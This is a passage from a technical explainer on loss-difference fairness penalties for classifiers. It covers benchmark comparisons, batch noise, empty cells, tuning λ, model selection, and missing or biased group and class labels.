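The penalty's result on Moji hardly changed, but some of the other methods improved a lot. GAP fell from 30.59 to 9.60 for adversarial training, from 36.81 to 14.40 for null-space projection, and from 15.36 to 9.45 for FairBatch. The penalty was therefore no longer the fairest method, and its earlier lead over these three came largely from their weaker tuning.

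The original rule of keeping accuracy close to each method's best may have contributed, because it can favour a weak setting for a method whose fairness improves only after some loss of accuracy. For *fairlib*, the researchers also used DTO, which gives more weight to large improvements in fairness. The within-class penalty ranked fifth by DTO of the eight bias-reduction methods on Moji and seventh on Bios. The differences on Moji were small, with the penalty at 26.97 and the best method at 26.27.

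On Bios, balanced training beat the penalty by 2.1 points of accuracy and 1.7 of fairness. Its accuracy is hard to reconcile with earlier results. The same kind of balancing with downsampling gave 79.4 percent in *Balancing out Bias* and 78.5 percent in Shen and colleagues' original comparison, but 83.8 percent in *fairlib*, higher than ordinary training. The *fairlib* paper describes this as similar to the original result and doesn't explain the difference of more than four points. The fairness gaps agree much better, at 9.7, 9.2 and 9.5 points across the three studies.

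The *fairlib* paper also plots results across a range of settings. On Bios, it suggests that the within-class penalty could be the best choice because the penalty achieves much better fairness than the other methods at comparable performance. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the table, which reports only one selected model per method. The penalty might do better for a developer who wants a very small gap than for one who chooses by DTO.

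### Loss differences in current research

Researchers have not yet agreed on how to rank these methods. Inconsistent experimental settings made earlier results hard to compare, so Han, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *FFB*, introduced a benchmark for methods that change training. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) notes that fairness methods often add complexity. A loss penalty has the advantage of being simpler, since it needs only a few averages and one extra term.

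Researchers still use the difference in loss between groups as the quantity to control. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a general version of Donini and colleagues' approach that covers both regression and classification, and both numerical and categorical protected attributes. Kliachkin and colleagues' 2026 benchmark defines equal opportunity as a limit on the difference between two groups' losses in the positive class. It uses US census data and can define up to 5.7 billion groups by combining attributes. Their general formula for several groups covers people of every true class. It compares each group's loss with the unweighted average of the group losses, so large groups have no extra influence, as in FairDRO.

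They selected three recent algorithms for enforcing such limits.

- The stochastic switching subgradient method checks the gap on a batch. If it is small enough, the next step lowers the ordinary loss. Otherwise, the step works only on the gap. For a limit on one class with two groups, such a step gives the worse-off cell a weight of 1, the better-off cell −1 and every other cell zero.
- SSL-ALM, an augmented Lagrangian method, combines a multiplier that builds up over time with a term proportional to the current violation. Its shift in weights can therefore respond to the size of the problem, while the within-class penalty always shifts them by λ.
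- Stochastic Ghost looks for a step that improves the ordinary loss while moving towards the limits, using a simplified model of both near the current parameters. It combines the answers from batches of different sizes to correct for sampling error.

Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for the full problem, in which the network is not smooth, the losses are not convex, and both the objective and the constraints come from random samples. A developer who replaces the penalty with a hard constraint therefore still has to check whether the trained network satisfies it.

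## What does it take to use the penalty in practice?

The penalty needs only a few extra lines of code. The harder requirements are enough examples of every cell, a λ tuned to the dataset, a clear rule for choosing the final model, and reliable group and class labels.

### Empty cells

A class with 0.4 percent of the data has about eight examples in a batch of 2,048. If a tenth of its members belong to the minority group, that group has 0.8 examples per batch on average, and about 44 percent of batches contain none. The average loss for an empty combination of class and group is zero divided by zero, which PyTorch returns as "not a number". One such value in the penalty spreads to the gradients and then to the model's weights at the next update, so the program has to check that each combination has examples before averaging its loss.

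The simplest safe rule is to skip empty cells. Kurian and colleagues do much the same with their own penalty, setting a term to zero when a batch lacks the examples needed to compute it. With two groups, skipping a cell makes the within-class penalty zero for that class, because the remaining group's loss is the class average. The global penalty still compares the remaining group's loss with the overall loss L.

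Setting the loss of an empty cell to zero would be a mistake, because the class would then contribute |0 − L(y)| = L(y) to the within-class penalty. This adds λ to the weight of the group that is present. In the example above, the majority would get this extra weight in 44 percent of batches.

Even when the code is correct, a cell with very few examples has an erratic influence on training. In a batch of 2,048, each example normally has a weight of about 0.05 percent. With λ = 0.01, an example that is alone in its cell gets about 21 times that weight if its loss is above the class average, and about minus 19 times that weight if its loss is below the average.

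Adding a second protected attribute makes the problem much worse. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues divided people by both gender and the wealth of their home country, which left 72,578 training biographies with both labels. Of these, 221 describe rappers, and only about 1 percent of those, or two, describe women from outside the wealthy countries. About one batch in 18 would include one of these women. The development set is less than a sixth the size of the training set, so it probably contains no rappers from this group, in which case the group's TPR for rappers can't be measured.

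### Noise that looks like unfairness

Suppose both groups in a class have the same true average loss, and individual losses have a standard deviation of 1. A batch contains eight examples from one group and two from the other. The difference between their average losses has a standard error of

√(1/8 + 1/2) ≈ 0.79.

If the difference is roughly normal, its expected absolute value is 0.79 × √(2/π), or about 0.63. The class therefore adds 0.63 to the penalty on average, even though the model treats the groups equally. A true gap of 0.4 would raise that average only to 0.71, and the wrong group would appear worse off in about 31 percent of batches.

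Because of this noise, a model can also lower the penalty without bringing the groups' true losses closer together. When the true losses are equal, the expected penalty is proportional to the spread of individual losses, so a model can lower it by making the losses within each cell more alike. It might do that by correcting its worst mistakes, or by becoming less confident about examples it already gets right.

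*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that its own unfairness penalty is biased when estimated from a sample. This is a problem for training on batches, because the usual convergence guarantee requires unbiased gradients. The paper corrects the bias by using batches of random size, none smaller than a chosen minimum.

#### Larger batches

Four times as many examples per batch would halve the expected penalty from noise, from 0.63 to 0.32, but each pass through the data would have fewer training steps. One pass through the Bios training data takes about 125 steps with batches of 2,048 and about 31 with batches of 8,192. Memory is unlikely to be a problem for a small classifier on fixed text representations, but it could be if the developer retrains the whole language model.

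Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) measured how batch size affects one of the fairness penalties in their library, *fairret*. They computed the penalty for an unfair income classifier on 39,133 test examples, split into batches of different sizes. Small batches overstated the penalty, but from about 1,024 examples per batch, the average closely matched the value for the full test set. They used batches of 4,096 in their experiments to be safe.

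Their test used demographic parity, which compares whole groups, so each average covered far more people than a typical Bios cell would. The smallest Bios cell, female rappers, has on average 0.35 examples in a batch of 1,024 and 1.4 in a batch of 4,096. Shen and colleagues tuned the batch size and chose 2,048 for both datasets, but don't report how other sizes performed.

Small batches are less of a problem for penalties designed for them. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* tested demographic parity penalties on Adult with batches of 1 to 64. Its own method, which has a convergence guarantee for small batches, did almost as well with batches of four as with the full dataset. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) reports that most of the methods it compared got worse with batches of eight or two. It attributes its own method's stability to an unbiased gradient estimate, which the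 absolute difference between two batch averages does not provide.

#### Stratified sampling

A developer can also fix the number of examples from each cell in each batch, so that no cell is empty. A batch of about 2,000 Bios biographies could hold 36 from each of the 56 cells. If the losses had a standard deviation of 1, noise would add about 0.19 per class to the within-class penalty.

To keep the ordinary loss unchanged, the program must multiply each cell's average loss by the cell's true share of the data. Without this step, the method becomes the balanced resampling described earlier. The drawbacks of sampling this way are that each batch repeats examples from the smallest cells and contains far fewer from the largest. The number of professors per batch, for example, would fall from about 610 to 72, which makes their contribution to the ordinary loss noisier.

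Stratified batches also avoid a problem caused by varying group proportions. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that when these proportions vary between batches, the gap over a whole dataset can differ from the gaps within batches. Suppose both groups have a loss of 0.2 in an easy batch and 1.0 in a hard one. If group 0 has eight examples in the easy batch and two in the hard one, and group 1 has the reverse, their overall losses are 0.36 and 0.84. The overall gap is 0.48, although neither batch has a gap. The effect should usually be small with random batches, and it disappears with fixed proportions.

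#### Running averages

The program could instead keep a running average of each cell's loss and use it to decide which group is worse off. Each time a cell appears in a batch, its running average might move a tenth of the way towards the new value. In the example with cells of eight and two, this would cut the standard error from 0.79 to about 0.18, so the program would identify the worse-off group correctly much more often. However, the averages lag behind when the model is changing quickly.

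Shen and colleagues did not test running averages. The closest evidence comes from FairDRO, where smoothing the group weights helped a lot on Adult but hardly at all on COMPAS.

### Choosing λ for a new dataset

A value of λ that works on one dataset can be far too large for another, because both penalties sum loss differences over all cells. Moji has four cells and Bios has 56, so gaps of the same size produce a within-class penalty 14 times as large on Bios. Averaging over cells instead of summing would remove this effect. The table converts Shen and colleagues' values of λ to the equivalent values for an averaged penalty by multiplying them by the number of cells.

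| Dataset and penalty | Published λ | Equivalent λ for an average over cells |
|---|---|---|
| Moji, both penalties | 0.5 | 2 |
| Bios, within-class | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Bios, global | 0.005 | 0.28 |

Averaging shrinks the 50-fold difference between the datasets to less than fourfold for the within-class penalty, and a 100-fold difference to about sevenfold for the global penalty. This gives the developer a better starting point for λ, but they still have to tune it, because the best value also depends on how large the losses are, how unequal the cells are and how much accuracy they will give up. Noise in small batches weakens the average push towards equality, so a λ tuned on them may be too strong on larger ones.

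Kurian and colleagues tuned the weights of their penalty separately for two medical image datasets and chose 0.5 for one and 0.6 for the other. They average their losses over diseases, which may partly explain why the two values are close.

A sensible search for the penalty strength covers several orders of magnitude, trying 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and so on. Comparing each value with the cells' shares of the data shows which cells could get a negative weight.

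The timing of the penalty may also matter. An untrained classifier gives every class roughly the same probability, so all cells have similar losses and both penalties are close to zero. Early progress that helps one group sooner than another raises the penalty. Buyl and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first 20 of 100 passes through the data so the model could learn something before the penalty constrained it. Shen and colleagues describe no such delay.

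### How much training data is enough?

Shen and colleagues varied the amount of training data for ordinary training, FairBatch and both penalties. FairBatch failed on samples of 1,000 or fewer Moji tweets, while both penalties still worked. With more tweets and the same skew, every method classified more accurately, and every method except ordinary training also became fairer (GAP fell).

On Bios with all 28 occupations, FairBatch did better than both penalties, especially on macro F1 and GAP.

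FairBatch's failure on small Moji samples may be due more to batch size than to a shortage of data. If the researchers kept batches of 2,048, a sample of 1,000 tweets fits into a single batch, so each pass is one training step and the limit of 60 passes allows at most 60 steps. FairBatch adjusts its sampling after each pass, so it would have changed the mix of data after every step, before the model could adapt. Training with smaller batches would test this explanation.

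A sample that fits into one batch also avoids the penalties' main weakness, which is batch noise in the cell averages. Even the smallest cells in a sample of 1,000 Moji tweets hold about 100 tweets each, but in 1,000 biographies, 22 of the 56 cells would hold fewer than five people on average. The success on small Moji samples is therefore weak evidence of how the penalties would perform on small datasets with many classes.

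### Choosing the final model

Each value of λ gives a different model, so the developer needs a rule for choosing among them. Shen and colleagues chose models whose accuracy was close to each method's best, but they did not set a threshold for how close it had to be.

The full and max versions of the within-class penalty show why that matters. On Bios, the full version scores 0.7 points lower in micro F1 than ordinary training and has a GAP of 12.80. The max version, which only adds weight to the worse-off group, scores 2.2 points lower than ordinary training but has a GAP of 8.98. A developer willing to lose three points of micro F1 would choose the max version, but if the limit were one point, they would choose the full version. The max version also has a slightly lower DTO, 22.0 compared with 22.5, measured from 100 percent on both axes.

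In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues compared null-space projection with three forms of adversarial training on biographies divided into four groups. The table shows each method's DTO (lower is better) under four of their seven rules, and its area (higher is better), which needs no rule.

| Rule for choosing the model | Null-space projection | Adversarial, one discriminator | Adversarial, several discriminators | Adversarial, with class labels |
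|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness within 10 points of ordinary accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| No rule: area under the trade-off curve | 39.8 | 43.6 | **44.5** | 44.0 |

Choosing a model by fairness alone can select a useless one. The fairest null-space model was perfectly fair on the test set but only 29.8 percent accurate. Professors make up 29.9 percent of the training biographies, so the model probably labelled everyone a professor.

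Its fairness on the development set was only 86.6, which is odd because a model that gives everyone the same label has no TPR gaps on any data. A default value for empty cells could explain the difference. If so, a developer's rule for empty cells can affect model selection as well as training.

#### The area under the trade-off curve

Han and colleagues avoid choosing a single model by varying a method's main setting and plotting the accuracy and fairness of each model. They keep the models that no other model beats on both measures and calculate the area under the curve these models form. A larger area means a better range of trade-offs.

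The area can reward a method for good results in a range nobody would use, such as very fair models with 40 percent accuracy. Han and colleagues therefore also propose a partial area, restricted to acceptable levels of accuracy, fairness or DTO. The area is useful for comparing methods, but a developer still has to choose one model to deploy. Han and colleagues did not calculate the area for either loss penalty.

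Fairness also depends on when training stops. Han and colleagues compare two ordinary models trained with the same settings and random seed, one saved after five passes through the data and the other after nine. Among disc jockeys, the later model treats the two economic groups about equally but favours one gender. The earlier model has gaps on both attributes but a higher overall TPR.

GAP is even noisier on the original Bios development set than on the test set, because the development set has only about 14 female rappers. A developer who tries many values of λ and takes the one with the lowest GAP will be choosing partly on random variation. Fixing the acceptable loss of accuracy in advance and repeating the training with several random seeds would reduce this risk.

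### When group labels are missing

The developer needs group labels in the training set to apply the penalty, and in the development and test sets to measure GAP, although the finished classifier does not use them. Shen and colleagues note in the *fairlib* paper that such labels are often unavailable because of privacy rules or ethical concerns, or because few users disclose them.

If only some examples have group labels, the program can compute the ordinary loss on all of them and the penalty on the labelled ones. This makes the cells smaller and the penalty noisier.

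Another option is to guess the groups from people's other features. Chaudhari, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Bias Mitigation through Proxy Sensitive Attribute Label Generation*, turn each person's features into a list of numbers, cluster similar people, and treat the clusters as protected groups. In their tests of two existing fairness methods, these proxy labels gave results comparable to those from the true labels. This works only if the features are correlated with the protected attribute strongly enough for the clusters to match real groups.

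Random errors in the group labels weaken the within-class penalty, but it still acts to reduce the same gap. If two groups are equal in size and 20 percent of each are mislabelled, a true loss gap of 0.4 would appear as 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24. The net shift in weight between the true groups would fall to 0.6λ, which a larger λ could offset. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a program predicts gender from writing style and the classifier does worst on women whose biographies resemble men's, the program may label those women as men and hide part of the gap.

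Some methods may need labels only on a small validation set. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) compares methods by their accuracy on the worst-performing group in CelebA and in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| The paper's method, applied to a finished model | None | 63.8% | 53.8% |
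| JTT, which gives more weight to misclassified examples | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| DFR, which retrains only the last layer | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO, which gives more weight to the worst group | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |

The last three rows come from an earlier study, which used a larger network for Waterbirds, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, DFR did about as well as Group DRO, even though DFR needed no group labels in the main training set. Shen and colleagues also train only a small classifier on top of a fixed model, so a developer might be able to apply their penalties to a small labelled set in the same way, if the set has enough examples of each cell.

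### When class labels are biased

The penalty equalises errors against the recorded class labels, so it can carry over any bias in them.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, but past assessors recorded all the men and only 70 of the women as qualified. A model accepts 80 percent of the people recorded as qualified in each group, plus 6 of the 30 women whom the assessors missed. The TPR calculated from the recorded labels is 80 percent for both groups, but the actual rate for women is (56 + 6) / 100, or 62 percent. The penalty also counts the 30 women as "unqualified", so it treats accepting them as an error.

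When recorded labels are wrong, the gap between groups can appear to shrink while it is growing. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* studied models that mark the outline of an object in an image, and shrank the recorded outlines in some of the women's pictures in a set of faces. As the share of altered pictures rose from 50 to 75 percent, the gap in accuracy between women and men fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the recorded outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original outlines.

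A penalty on equalised odds, computed from the recorded outlines, didn't help. With half of the women's pictures altered, the true gap was 5.7 points with the penalty and 5.5 without it. On a set of skin images, the penalty reduced the gap between darker and lighter skin from 19.6 to 13.9 points, but average accuracy fell by 1.9 points. The paper's own method learns each group's labelling style and applies the more reliable one to everyone. It cut the gap on faces to 0.5 points, but the developer has to know which group has the better labels.

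*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* instead corrects for label bias by reweighting the examples. It assumes that the recorded labels are as close as possible to the true ones, given a certain amount of bias. In the simplest case, biased assessors multiply the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. If they halve the odds for every woman, giving women with positive labels twice the weight of women with negative labels restores the true odds.

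The difficulty is finding the factor. For demographic parity, the method assumes that the same share of people in every group deserves a positive label, and adjusts the weights until the model's predictions match that assumption. The recorded data can't show whether the assumption is true.

A developer can at least look for signs of biased labels before training. The segmentation paper compares recorded labels with a model's confident predictions on pictures left out of its training. The rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1 to 9.3 percent when a quarter of their outlines were wrong, and to 15.0 percent when half were wrong. For men, it stayed at about 3 percent. The signal weakened when all of the women's outlines were wrong, because the model had learned the errors. Independent experts can catch such errors by relabelling a small sample from each group.
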